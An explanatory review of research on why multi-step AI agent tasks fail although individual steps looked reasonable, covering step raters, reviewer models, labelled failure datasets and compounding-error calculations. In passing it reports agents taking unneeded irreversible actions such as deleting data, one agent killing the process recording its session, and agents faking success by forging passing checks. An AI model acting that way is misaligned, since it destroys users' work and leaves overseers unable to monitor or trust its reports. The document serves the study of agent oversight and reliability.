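# Failed multi-step agent tasks whose individual steps looked reasonable

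## How can a task fail when every step was reasonable?

An AI agent combines a language model, a program that generates text, with software that lets it act, for example by running commands, querying a database, editing files or sending messages. It carries out a task in a series of steps. In many systems, a person or a second model checks the steps one at a time, on the assumption that if every step is sound, the task should succeed.

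*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, reports that agents frequently fail tasks even when they get the large majority of their tool calls right. Often this happens because one of the steps was bad and whoever was checking missed it. But a task can also fail even if every step was reasonable when the agent took it. This happens in four main ways: small errors add up, an early choice causes problems later, steps rely on contradictory assumptions about the world, or the agent drops part of its goal midway.

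### How an agent works

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a text containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the model produces a final message. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop more generally, as an agent observing its environment, planning, acting, updating its memory and observing again.

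A step is one pass through the loop and consists of the agent's reasoning, the action it takes and the response it gets back. A run, which most papers call a trajectory, is the ordered sequence of all steps on one task.

An agent's beliefs can differ from the world state, the actual condition of the files, databases and accounts it acts on, because the model sees that state only through the responses in its record. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its run with the message "Your flight has been booked". The outcome, meaning whether the agent accomplished the task, depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a study of where long runs go wrong, likewise counts a run as failed if its final state does not satisfy the goal.

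The record also grows with every step, and a model can take in only so much text at once. Bolin explains that once the record passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version that represents what has happened so far, a process called compaction, and the run continues from there. An instruction that is missing from the shorter version no longer guides the agent.

### What it means to approve a step

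A step rater is a person or model that approves, rejects or scores one step at a time. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software built around agents, distinguishes approval before execution, where the agent pauses and asks, from review after execution, where someone inspects the result before the agent continues. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead had people read finished runs and mark individual steps as correct or incorrect.

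Both kinds of rater are in everyday use. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user has to approve most file edits, commands and network requests in Manual mode, while a second model reviews actions in auto mode. In OpenAI's Codex, approval requests go to the user by default but can go to a reviewer agent.

Raters see different amounts of information about each step. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) point out that a typical approval prompt shows only the next step. They built four versions of such a prompt. The first briefly describes the action, and the second adds exact details, such as which file goes to whom. The third adds the user's original restrictions and a log of all earlier events. The fourth presents the same facts as the third but links the relevant earlier events to the pending action. The model that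 reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode doesn't exactly match any of these. When Claude Code sends its own review requests, the model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, apart from simple lookups. Anthropic removes the responses to those actions so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot steer the verdict.

### Three readings of "reasonable"

A step is locally reasonable if a competent rater would approve it given the information available when the agent took it. This definition is ambiguous because "available" can mean three things.

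A step can be judged reasonable based on the step alone (its reasoning, action and response), on the step and the run so far, or on everything anyone could have found out at that moment, including facts that no step had yet uncovered.

Whether a step counts as reasonable can depend on the information used to judge it. In a case from Rahman and colleagues, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space. It cleared the largest directory it could find and finished the job, and the automatic test scored the run as solved. The directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Rahman and colleagues describe every step as locally reasonable. That seems right if the deletion is judged on its own, since a full disk blocks the work and deleting files frees space. It is still right given the run so far, provided no earlier response had mentioned the experiment. But looking inside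 the directory would probably have revealed what it held, and anyone who counts that as available information should not call the deletion reasonable.

A step can look acceptable on its own but break the user's instructions because of what the agent did earlier. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Later the agent asks to send the auditor a file. Both the tool and the recipient are permitted, but several steps earlier the agent had filled that file with raw invoice rows. Hossain and colleagues call a violation local when a reviewer can see it in the proposed action alone, and cumulative when a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the action to earlier events.

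People who label failed runs mostly judge each step by the run up to that point. Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) likewise defines an erroneous step relative to the task and the steps before it. This limit makes sense because an agent could always run one more check, and a rater who insisted on every possible check would approve almost nothing. Under the widest reading of "reasonable", a step therefore has to be judged by what someone could have found out with sensible effort, and people will disagree about how much effort is sensible.

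The claim that every step in a failed run was reasonable is incomplete until it is clear which of the three readings of "reasonable" is meant, and everything that follows depends on that reading.

### An invented example: moving a shop's customer records

In this invented case, a bicycle shop wants to move all its customer records from an old database to a new one over a weekend, before it opens on Monday. The owner gives the job to an agent and sets two standing constraints, which apply for the whole run. The agent may leave at most fifty records for staff to enter by hand, and it must send nothing to customers who have opted out of messages. The job includes the shop's loyalty card holders, but an outside supplier keeps that list and cannot share it before delivering it on Sunday evening.

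To keep extra load off the website, the agent copies from a standby, a duplicate of the old database that a background program keeps up to date. After each step, whichever employee is free reviews it. The employee sees only that step and the owner's instructions as they appear in the agent's record, and either lets the run continue or stops it.

| Step | What the rater saw | Why approval was fair |
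|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saturday morning: the agent lists the tables in the old database. | This changes nothing. |
| 2 | It creates the new customer table and keeps the old customer numbers. | Every number is unique, and customers have them on their receipts. |
| 3 | From noon it copies names and birth dates from the standby. It sets aside 18 records with impossible dates. | Only staff can correct the dates, and 18 is well under fifty. |
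| 4 | It copies postal addresses and sets aside 20 other records that lack a postcode. | Guessing postcodes would be worse, and 20 is under fifty. |
| 5 | It copies email addresses and sets aside 21 further records with unusable ones. | As before, 21 is under fifty. |
| 6 | It copies past orders and attaches each one to a customer number. | Orders have to follow their customers, and the number is the obvious link. |
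| 7 | Sunday morning: it copies from the live database every record that has changed since Saturday noon, when copying began. | Customers kept updating their details in the meantime. |
| 8 | It writes to all customers and asks them to set a new password. | Nobody can log in on Monday without one, and no instruction on the screen forbids it. |
| 9 | Sunday evening: it loads the list of card holders. The new database rejects every card whose number already belongs to another customer. | The list is part of the job, and the rejection protected existing records. |
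| 10 | It leaves the rejected cards out and reports the clash to the owner. | With a few hours left, an honest report beats a hasty rebuild. |

On Monday the shop has four separate problems, one of each kind.

**Small errors that add up.** The agent set aside 18, then 20, then 21 records, for a total of 59, when the owner's limit was 50. Each step was reasonable on its own, but step 5 was not reasonable given the earlier steps, because it took the total past the limit. A rater who could see all three steps could have added the counts and caught this. If the agent had instead garbled a few records each time without noticing, there would have been no counts to add.

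A task can fail because the agent loses track of an instruction partway through. Between steps 7 and 8 the agent's record reached its limit and the software compacted it. The shorter version kept the task and the fifty-record limit but lost the rule about messages, so the employee who rated step 8 never saw that rule. Whether step 8 was reasonable given the run so far depends on whether it is judged against Saturday's original record, which contains the rule, or Sunday's compacted one. Anthropic warns Claude Code users about a similar problem. The reviewing model re-reads the user's stated limits from the transcript at each check, so a limit can be lost when compaction removes the message that stated it. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to set a fixed rule instead. An agent can also lose track of an instruction that is still in its record. In an example from Wang and colleagues,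 a user tells an agent never to touch the payments part of a database, and a later clean-up step proposes deleting an index there.

**Contradictory assumptions.** The program that updates the standby had stopped at midnight on Friday. Steps 3 to 6 therefore copied the shop's data as of Friday night, while step 7 was based on the assumption that the copy was current as of noon on Saturday. Any change customers made in those twelve hours is missing from the new database. No response in the run showed that the standby was out of date, so approval was reasonable even from a rater who had read everything. It was not reasonable given what could have been checked, because one query for the time of the last update would have revealed the gap.

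**An early choice can cause a late failure.** The supplier numbered its cards without regard to the shop's customer numbers, so some cards carry numbers that already belong to other people. The shop's till can find a customer only by the number on the card, so the agent can't renumber the cards. It could renumber the existing customers, but by Sunday evening names, addresses and orders all depend on those numbers, and there is no time to redo them. Step 2 caused this problem, though it was reasonable on all three readings. A very cautious designer might have issued fresh numbers on Saturday, but receipts would no longer have matched, and nobody had evidence then that the change was worth that drawback.

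Real runs can also go wrong in more than one way. Wang and colleagues sorted failed runs into seven categories of their own and counted them, allowing several labels per run because an agent may lose a constraint, misread its surroundings and build on an earlier mistake all in the same run. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* counts a step as contributing to a failure even if correcting that step alone would not have rescued the run. This applies to the shop, where fixing any one of the four problems would leave the other three.

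### An ordinary failure, for contrast

Now suppose that in the same task the employees approve actions before the agent carries them out. Halfway through the copying, the agent asks to delete the backup of the old database. The request names the backup, and the agent's own reasoning mentions that the addresses have yet to be moved. The employee clicks "approve". An hour later the copying fails, and there is nothing to go back to. (Wang and colleagues list a deletion of this sort, made before the transfer was complete, among their examples of planning errors.)

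This step was wrong even when judged alone, and the wider context only makes it worse. Everything the employee needed to refuse was on the screen. Such lapses are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which paid testers worked through a coding session where the researchers had replaced one routine approval request with a plainly dangerous command. Most of the testers approved it, while auto mode's reviewing model blocked most of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the direction of the result is believable, and it suggests that a more attentive rater is the remedy for an ordinary failure.

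In hindsight, the deleted backup and the customer numbers in step 2 can seem like similar mistakes. *TRAJDEBUG* looks for the decisive error, a step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Keeping the backup would have saved the first run, and different numbers would at least have let the loyalty cards in. But a more attentive employee would have refused to delete the backup, while even the most attentive one would have approved step 2. One example cannot settle whether, in principle, whole classes of failure would get past any rater, however skilled.

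## What do labelled records of failed runs show?

One way to find out how often runs fail without a visibly bad step is to have people read real agent runs. Three collections from 2026 do this on a fairly large scale, but the researchers asked their annotators different questions, and the results depend heavily on the question asked.

### How researchers built the collections

Rahman and colleagues based their collection, TRAVERSE, on 2,518 runs. Agents did tasks in a command-line terminal in 1,851 of them, fixed reported problems in existing software in 565, and analysed biological data in 102. The terminal and software runs average about 30 steps, and the longest has 200.

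A step counts as a mistake in TRAVERSE if it meets three conditions: it is a decision that changes something rather than a lookup, it is wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, and it sends the task away from any path that could still solve it. Annotators applied these conditions to the agent's reasoning and action but not to the response, which the agent doesn't control.

Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled disagreements. The two reached a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, so the two mostly agreed. Every step in the terminal and software runs has a label, which Rahman and colleagues checked against the existing data sets the runs came from. In the science runs, they marked only the first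 mistake.

The annotators can't have applied the third condition literally, because they also marked a mistake in 343 runs where the agent went on to solve the task. That would be impossible if the marked step had closed off every path to a solution. They probably asked whether the step took the run in a wrong direction, which is close to the wording Rahman and colleagues gave the models they tested.

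The paper is a September 2026 preprint with gaps and inconsistent numbers. In several places, a note in square brackets replaces a result. The introduction gives the number of runs as 2,620 instead of 2,518. The difference equals the number of science runs, so perhaps somebody counted those twice. Rahman and colleagues selected 1,423 of the runs for testing models, but that selection includes 600 software runs when the full set has only 565. They also call their findings on whether agents notice mistakes, whether agents recover from them, and how the three kinds of task differ directional, because the samples are smaller. The broad patterns should still hold, but differences of a few percentage points may not.

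Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had people label all 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs. Five models each attempted the same 200 tasks, drawn from four existing test sets: HotpotQA (questions that take several look-ups in Wikipedia), GAIA (research on the web), BFCL (sequences of tool calls) and τ²-Bench (customer service under company rules). Annotators marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral. Neutral steps are reasonable but make no real progress, such as opening a valid link that turns out to be dead. Two annotators labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of steps (kappa 0.767). They could see labels from three models, which might have swayed them. A different group relabelled 100 runs without seeing the models' labels and matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps, which suggests any influence was limited.

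Wang and colleagues built HORIZON to study what happens as tasks get longer. They lengthened tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots in controlled ways, either by adding steps that no solution can skip or by joining several tasks into one. Variants of GPT-5 and Claude 4 produced over 3,100 runs on more than 700 tasks. (The paper gives 3,100 as the number of all runs in one place and of failed runs in another.) A model read the failed runs and sorted them into the seven categories of failure, with labels applying to whole runs. Two people labelled 40 of the failed runs and agreed with a kappa of 0.61, while the model agreed with one person at 0.84. Forty runs is a small sample for checking labels on thousands, and it's a little odd that the model agreed with a person better than two people agreed with each other.

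### Failed runs with no marked mistake

According to Rahman and colleagues, about 43% of failed runs had no turning point. They call this diffuse failure, where no single step explains the outcome and the failure builds up gradually over several weak decisions. In such a run, annotators might find three or four doubtful steps but no clearly bad one.

TRAVERSE labels steps only as correct or incorrect, so a failed run with "no turning point" is one in which every step was labelled correct. The published counts fit this. Annotators marked a mistake in 1,126 runs, and agents solved 343 of those, leaving 783 failures. Adding the 588 diffuse failures gives 1,371 failed runs, of which 588 is 43%. No label supports the interpretation that diffuse failures build up gradually.

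Of all the numbers in the three collections, the 43% is the closest to a count of failures in which every step deserved approval, but it mixes several kinds of failure. In some of the 588 runs, each step may really have been sound on the evidence, and the run failed because of how the steps combined or because of a fact nobody had uncovered. Wang and colleagues retell a case of steps combining badly in a real email system, where agents kept storing large attachments until the mail server stopped working, although storing each one was fine by itself. In other runs, the annotators may have missed a mistake. The definition could also have excluded what went wrong, since failing to check something isn't obviously a decision that changes anything. Or the agent may have run out of steps, or the automatic test may have rejected acceptable work. Nobody has separated these explanations, so the 43%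 is best read as a rough ceiling on how often a competent rater who could see the run so far would have approved every step of a failed run.

Runs without a marked mistake make up 50% of the failures in software work, 43% in terminal work and 28% in the small set of science runs. These figures are upper limits on the share of failures in which every step looked reasonable.

The same counts allow a comparison that Rahman and colleagues don't make. In terminal work, agents solved the task in about 19% of the runs with a marked mistake and about half of the runs without one. In software work, the figures are about 72% and 76%, so knowing that a run contained a marked mistake barely helps predict whether the agent fixed the bug. These figures are reconstructed from rounded percentages and could be off by a few points, but the gap in software work is small either way. Rahman and colleagues attribute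 the high recovery rate in software work to feedback from programmers' tools, since a failing test exposes an error even when the agent's own reasoning doesn't. That seems right, though it doesn't explain why about a quarter of the software runs without a marked mistake failed.

### Why one mistake can produce many wrong labels

Fan and colleagues measured the share of steps in failed runs that were correct. It was 25.5% on HotpotQA, 27.1% on GAIA, 47.3% on τ²-Bench and 64.3% on BFCL. Including neutral steps, which a rater would normally accept too, raises the range to roughly 35% to 68%.

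These shares probably understate how much of a failed run looks fine one step at a time. Once a step was wrong, the annotators also marked as incorrect every later step that depended on it, until the agent corrected the error or moved on to something unrelated. Suppose an agent looks up a city's population, misreads one digit, and then divides the number by the city's area. A rater who saw only the division would rightly approve it, but the annotators' rule counts it as incorrect because its input is wrong.

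A step's label in AgentProcessBench therefore depends on what happened earlier in the run and on whether the step builds on it, so two identical steps can get opposite labels. This suits Fan and colleagues' purpose, which was to test models that score an agent's steps, because such a model shouldn't give credit for careful work on a false premise. To test whether the rule helps, they also had models score eight attempts at each of a set of GAIA tasks, with and without the rule, and used the scores to pick one attempt per task. With the rule, the success rate rose from 50.9% to 64.2% for one scoring model and from 52.8% to 58.5% for another, but fell from 52.8% to 49.1% for a third. The percentages fit a set of 53 tasks, which would make the differences seven, three and two tasks, so the evidence for the rule is mild.

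The rule does undermine one of their conclusions. Because failed runs contain a higher proportion of incorrect steps, Fan and colleagues infer that failure comes from an accumulation of local mistakes and not from a single wrong action. But under their rule, a single early error causes a long series of steps to be labelled incorrect, so one mistake would also produce a high proportion of incorrect steps.

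TRAVERSE judges each step separately and finds far fewer wrong steps than AgentProcessBench. Among its runs with at least one mistake, which are around 30 steps long, software runs contain about 2.8 wrong steps on average and terminal runs about 7.5. In AgentProcessBench's failed runs, between 32% and 65% of steps are incorrect. The tasks are different, so the labelling rule can't explain the entire gap, but it must explain some of it.

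A high proportion of correct steps isn't a sign of a good agent either. Of the five models that Fan and colleagues ran, the small Qwen3-4B solved the fewest tasks but had a relatively high proportion of correct steps. They found that it tended to give up early on hard tasks, before it could make many errors. A run that stops early can fail even if every step in it was correct.

### What happens after a mistake, and what "correct" leaves out

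In TRAVERSE, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs where they made a mistake. In 38.5% of the runs with a mistake, the agent never acknowledged having gone wrong, according to a model that read the agents' reasoning afterwards. When agents did notice a mistake, it was usually because of an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. Wrong steps also tend to cluster, since one makes another much more likely.

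Agents that noticed their first mistake did little better than agents that didn't. In software work, both groups solved 76% of tasks. In terminal work, agents that noticed solved 18% and the others solved 16%. Success seems to depend on whether the environment lets an agent confirm a fix after it notices a mistake. Rahman and colleagues call these findings, among others, directional.

Failed runs often began with mistakes that were less visible than later ones. Rahman and colleagues had a model sort the 6,967 marked mistakes by type. Faulty actions, such as commands that the system rejects, make up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors make up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first ones. A rater who intervenes at every rejected command will therefore often be reacting to a misunderstanding from several steps earlier. The sorting is reliable only for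 broad families of mistakes, since two models agreed on the family with a kappa of 0.66 but on the exact type with a kappa of 0.30.

The last step was labelled correct in 84.1% of the failed terminal and software runs (the caption of the corresponding chart gives 83.5%), so a person who checked only how those runs ended would have seen nothing wrong. This count includes all the failed runs with no marked mistakes, whose last step is correct by definition. Without them, the share would be roughly 70%.

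TRAVERSE labels a step "correct" if it makes progress on the task, so a correct step can still do damage. A separate safety audit, also carried out by models, found 65 unsafe actions in the runs. Annotators had labelled 54% of the unsafe steps as correct. None of the actions was necessary for the task, three quarters were irreversible, and the agent almost never acknowledged any risk. Most overwrote files, deleted data or destroyed databases. In one run the agent killed the process that was recording its session, and the test still scored the task as solved.

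The audit found an irreversible destructive action in between 3 and 14 of the runs scored as solved, depending on which model did the judging. It is also unclear how the audit found its cases. Rahman and colleagues write that a keyword search proposed the candidates, but also that a keyword search alone would have missed 77% of them. Even so, the overlap with "correct" labels means that some runs in the 43%, where every step was labelled correct, may contain steps that a competent rater should have rejected, because the annotators weren't asking about harm.

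Some agents also faked success, for example by submitting placeholder work or forging a passing check. This happened most often in open-ended, science-style tasks, where no automatic test would expose it.

### Do longer tasks fail for different reasons?

Wang and colleagues found that as web, operating system and database tasks get longer, agents' success rates hold up or fall slowly at first and then collapse. The collapse comes after very little lengthening on web tasks and somewhat later on the other two. On robot tasks, success rates fall steeply from the start.

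They also conclude that the causes of failure change with task length, and that planning errors and memory failures come to dominate in long tasks. This would matter a good deal for raters, since someone who sees only the current step can't tell that an earlier instruction was forgotten. But the evidence doesn't fully support the claim, because the main text's chart of failure types splits them by domain and not by task length, so it can't show a shift. It does show that planning errors and memory problems account for a substantial portion of failures overall.

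Another problem is that three of the seven categories require an agent to have a long history. These are forgetting an instruction, losing information because the record has grown too long, and building on one's own earlier mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe all three as rare in short tasks. Their share would therefore rise with task length almost by definition.

In TRAVERSE, by contrast, faults of memory and context make up 1.2% of all labelled mistakes, and their share stays low throughout the runs. Faults with tools and setup drop from 14% of mistakes in the first third of a run to about 3% in the last third, while problems such as declaring the task done too soon or not checking the work appear only late.

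The two results don't flatly contradict each other, because Rahman and colleagues counted individual mistakes by their position in a run, while Wang and colleagues counted types of failure per run on tasks of varying length. They also defined their categories differently. When an agent disregards an explicit limit, Rahman and colleagues call it a planning fault, whereas Wang and colleagues call it forgetting if the agent had been told of the limit earlier and stopped attending to it. Someone would have to label the same runs under both schemes to find out how much of the difference is real.

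Better evidence supports a simpler pattern, that longer runs contain more errors. *TRAJDEBUG* reports that in a sample of 50 failed runs from two other test sets, the average number of errors per run rose with run length. A run with more errors also has more possible causes of its failure.

### How well do models find the first mistake?

People can't read every run, so researchers have tried using models to do it. Rahman and colleagues gave six large models complete runs containing a mistake and asked each for the number of the step where the first mistake occurred. On software runs, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified the correct step in 26.8% of cases and the worst, Claude Opus 4.6, in 7.2%. On terminal runs, scores ranged from 22.7% to 32.3%, with GPT-5.5 scoring highest. Counting answers within three steps of the correct one raised GPT-5.5's score on software runs from 21.9% to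 48.7%, so its answers were often close to the first mistake. Most of the six models now have successors, which may do better.

Rahman and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell flawed runs from sound ones, which they describe as far easier. They measured this with F1, a score that combines the share of flawed runs a model catches with the share of the runs it flags that are actually flawed. The best F1 was 69.9% on software runs and 88.2% on terminal runs. Calling every run flawed would score 67.5% and 85.7%, since 306 of the 600 software runs and 541 of the 721 terminal runs contain a mistake. The best models therefore barely beat that strategy on these long runs. They were clearly better only on the short science runs, where the best F1 was 80.0% and calling every run flawed would score about 54%.

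The models also erred in opposite directions. On software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the flawed ones, but about two in five of its flags were false alarms, so using it as a rater would interrupt a lot of good work. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% and would let most bad runs pass.

Fan and colleagues ran a similar test with 20 models on shorter runs. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, was right about the first error in 65.8% of runs. This score isn't comparable with those on TRAVERSE, because models also earned a point for correctly saying that a run contained no error. The models tended to approve steps and had particular trouble with neutral ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that neutral steps are hard to judge on the spot because the usefulness of an exploratory step often becomes clear only later, for instance when the agent does or doesn't use what it found.

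Finding the first error is harder in longer runs. Rahman and colleagues also say this, but the chart that should confirm it within each domain is one of the placeholders in their paper. Fan and colleagues found that accuracy on the first error dropped by 11 to 22 points on the longest quarter of runs in each test set.

Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 labelled runs. Scout first learned to imitate written analyses that agreed with the human labels, then wrote its own and was rewarded for matching the labels. Most steps are correct, so a model that approved every step would usually be right. For the step labels, the reward multiplied accuracy on correct steps by accuracy on wrong steps, so such a model would earn nothing. Averaging the two would have given it half marks.

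When there were several attempts at the same task, picking the one that Scout rated highest raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. The SWE-bench gain is small, and letting Gemini 3 Flash choose gave 77.4%, three fewer tasks solved out of 500. Rahman and colleagues also state that Scout locates first mistakes better than the large models do, but their tables don't include its score for that. A model could do well at picking good runs by judging their outcomes, without knowing where the bad runs went wrong.

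### Decisive errors

The first mistake in a run is not necessarily the one that made it fail, so much of the research on failed runs looks for the decisive error instead. *TRAJDEBUG*, following an earlier benchmark called Who&When, defines a decisive error as one where replacing the agent's action with a correct one would make the task succeed, provided the earlier steps stayed the same and the rest of the run unfolded correctly. A run may have several decisive errors, and the aim is to find the earliest.

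Who&When, from 2025, is the usual benchmark for finding where a failed run went wrong. It contains 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems, and people marked the decisive step and the agent responsible in each one. The 126 runs by systems that an algorithm assembled average about nine steps, and the 58 by systems that people designed average about 52.

Giving a model the entire run and asking for the decisive step works badly. In *Defa*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried this with three recent models, which identified the step correctly in 14.7% to 17.9% of runs. More elaborate methods do better, mostly by working out which steps relied on which earlier ones. This helps because the failed retries after a mistake are often more conspicuous than the mistake, a problem that Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) call downstream contamination in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents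 Go Wrong*. Their method scores every step for signs of error and passes some of the later steps' scores back to the earlier steps they depend on. In *FALAT*, Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026) also trace dependencies to separate steps that introduce an error from steps that inherit it.

| Method | Algorithm-built systems (126 runs) | Hand-built systems (58 runs) | All 184 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a model once about the whole run | – | – | 14.7–17.9% |
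| *TRAJDEBUG* | 48.4% | 22.4% | – |
| Rafi and colleagues | 46.0% | 29.1% | – |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, tested on half of each set | 47.6% | 34.5% | – |
| Deng and colleagues | – | – | 52.7% |

Each score is the share of runs in which the method named exactly the right step. The scores aren't strictly comparable, since the methods use different underlying models, and half of the hand-built set is only 29 runs. Still, the best-scoring method so far, from October 2026, misses the marked step nearly half the time. More forgiving scores don't mean much here. Deng and colleagues also count answers within three steps of the right one, but that range can cover most of a nine-step run. By this measure, asking a model once does about as well as their own method.

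Deng and colleagues got much higher scores on Who&When Pro, a later test set in which researchers planted the errors. Their method found the planted error in 80.3% of 300 runs, and a model asked once was right about 70% of the time, compared with under 18% on the original runs. Some of the newer runs have more than one accepted answer, and the two sets differ in other ways, but the size of the jump suggests that models can often find the step at fault when there definitely is one. In natural failures, people have to decide which step was at fault, and that may be harder.

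The definition doesn't settle it for them, because it leaves open what "unfold correctly" means. If it means that the agent makes no further mistakes after the correction, then fixing the first mistake always leads to success, provided the task was still solvable. The earliest decisive error is then always the first mistake, even if later mistakes would each have been fatal. If the agent instead goes on to make its later mistakes anyway, a run with two independent fatal mistakes has no decisive error, because fixing either one leaves the other. Rafi and colleagues take a position between these two, letting the later steps adapt to the correction, but they don't specify how well the agent would do from there. An annotator who has only the record must imagine it. Deng and colleagues mention other methods that rerun the agent with one step changed, which at least provides evidence of what would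 have happened.

In practice annotators don't seem to follow either reading to the letter. In its sample of 50 failed runs, *TRAJDEBUG* found 381 errors, and the annotators named one in each run as critical. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 205, and 22 were never repaired but did no harm. The remaining 104 persisted until the end, about two per run. On the generous reading, even a repaired error would count as decisive if it came first, and yet annotators pass over such errors and pick the one they hold responsible. On the strict reading, some of these runs may have no decisive error, since other errors were still in place when the run failed. (Some of the 104 were probably consequences of the critical one, and would have vanished with it.)

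"The earliest step whose correction would have saved the run" is thus partly a convention, and annotators who follow it always name a step because they have to. For its own larger test set, *TRAJDEBUG* had three people mark the critical step in each failed run and kept the runs on which at least two agreed. That left out under 2% of the customer-service runs and about 8% of the long software runs. Agreement was very high on the customer-service runs (kappa 0.91) and lower on the software runs (0.67). These figures show that people can apply the convention consistently, but not that each run had a single cause, because annotators couldn't answer "no single step". TRAVERSE allowed roughly that answer, since annotators could leave a run without a first mistake, and they did so for 43% of the failures.

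Rafi and colleagues define the error behind a failed run as the smallest set of steps that, if all corrected, would have produced the right result, so the error can span several steps. The usual decisive error is the special case where that set has one step. They mostly work with this case because it is what the benchmark's labels provide.

In the invented bicycle shop, the smallest set would have four members: the step that kept the old customer numbers, the first copy from the outdated standby, the batch that took the unfinished records past fifty, and the message to all customers. Keeping the old numbers belongs in the set even though it was a reasonable choice on Saturday. Deng and colleagues, however, require a decisive step to be an error. Their definition excludes keeping the old numbers and leaves the shop's run with no decisive error, because correcting everything that was wrong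 at the time would still leave the agent with a list of rejected cards on Sunday evening.

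## How do small errors add up over many steps?

An agent can be reliable at each step and still fail most long tasks. If it gets each step right independently with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the run, then a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 10-step run succeeds 90% of the time, a 100-step run 37%, and a 500-step run less than 1%.

A rater who is 99% sure that each of 100 steps is correct has good reason to approve every one, but should still expect a mistake somewhere in the run.

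The formula also gives the longest task that an agent can finish at a chosen success rate s. Solving pⁿ = s for the number of steps gives H = ln s / ln p. For a success rate of 50%, an accuracy of 99% allows about 69 steps and an accuracy of 99.9% about 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula and stresses the benefit of small gains in accuracy. When accuracy is already high, H at a 50% success rate is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the agent can finish. The paper also reports a test in which models added up long lists of numbers in a single reply. At a success rate of 80%, GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. By the formula, these results correspond to step accuracies of 99.99% and 99.95%, which would be hard to distinguish by testing single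 steps.

The formula assumes independence, meaning that a step's chance of being right doesn't depend on what happened before it. It also assumes that the agent never recovers from an error. Sinha and colleagues adopt both assumptions only for illustration, and neither holds in real runs.

### What a rater adds

Suppose each step has a chance e of being wrong, and a rater catches a share r of the wrong steps and has them corrected. The chance that a step is wrong and stays wrong is then e(1 − r), and a run of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

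Suppose an agent makes an error on 3% of its steps, a rater catches 80% of those errors, and a run takes 100 steps. The rater misses an error on 0.6% of steps, so the run succeeds about 55% of the time, compared with less than 5% without the rater. For 95% of runs to succeed, the rater would have to catch more than 98% of the errors.

This calculation leaves out false alarms. If the rater also rejected 5% of the sound steps, they would stop each run about five times unnecessarily while catching two or three real errors.

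The formula also treats r as a fixed property of the rater, but r depends on the error. An 80% catch rate could mean that the rater has an 80% chance of spotting any error, or that the rater always spots four kinds of error and never spots a fifth, such as a misread digit that yields a plausible number. With one rater, the success rate is 55% in either case. Adding a second rater of the same quality raises it to 89% if the two miss errors independently, but leaves it at 55% if they miss the same ones.

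An agent that repairs some of its own errors raises the success rate the same way a rater does. TRAVERSE doesn't provide a value for r, though, because its recovery rate is measured per run, and the models tested on it searched finished runs for one step instead of judging each step as it happened.

### Does accuracy hold up as a run gets longer?

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. They scored each turn on its own, counting it as right if the model added correctly to the total it had last reported, even if that total was already wrong.

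All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, reached turn 15 without an error in fewer than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, 86% of runs would have got that far without an error, so accuracy must have dropped after the first turn.

The drop in accuracy had two likely causes. The text the model had to read was getting longer, and it contained more and more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers and measured accuracy on turn 100. With every earlier answer corrected, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, so length alone accounted for some of the drop. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. Much larger models, with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect on turn 100 after a clean history, but wrong answers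 in the history still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suspect that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake.

Thinking models, which reason at length before they answer, didn't show the effect. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were as accurate after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. These models are also trained by rewarding success, which may weaken the habit of continuing the text, and their earlier reasoning is deleted from the record, so each turn starts fairly fresh. Models without thinking did much better when shown only the most recent turns. This works only because the latest total contains everything the next turn needs. Telling models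 to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results, partly because they made new errors while checking.

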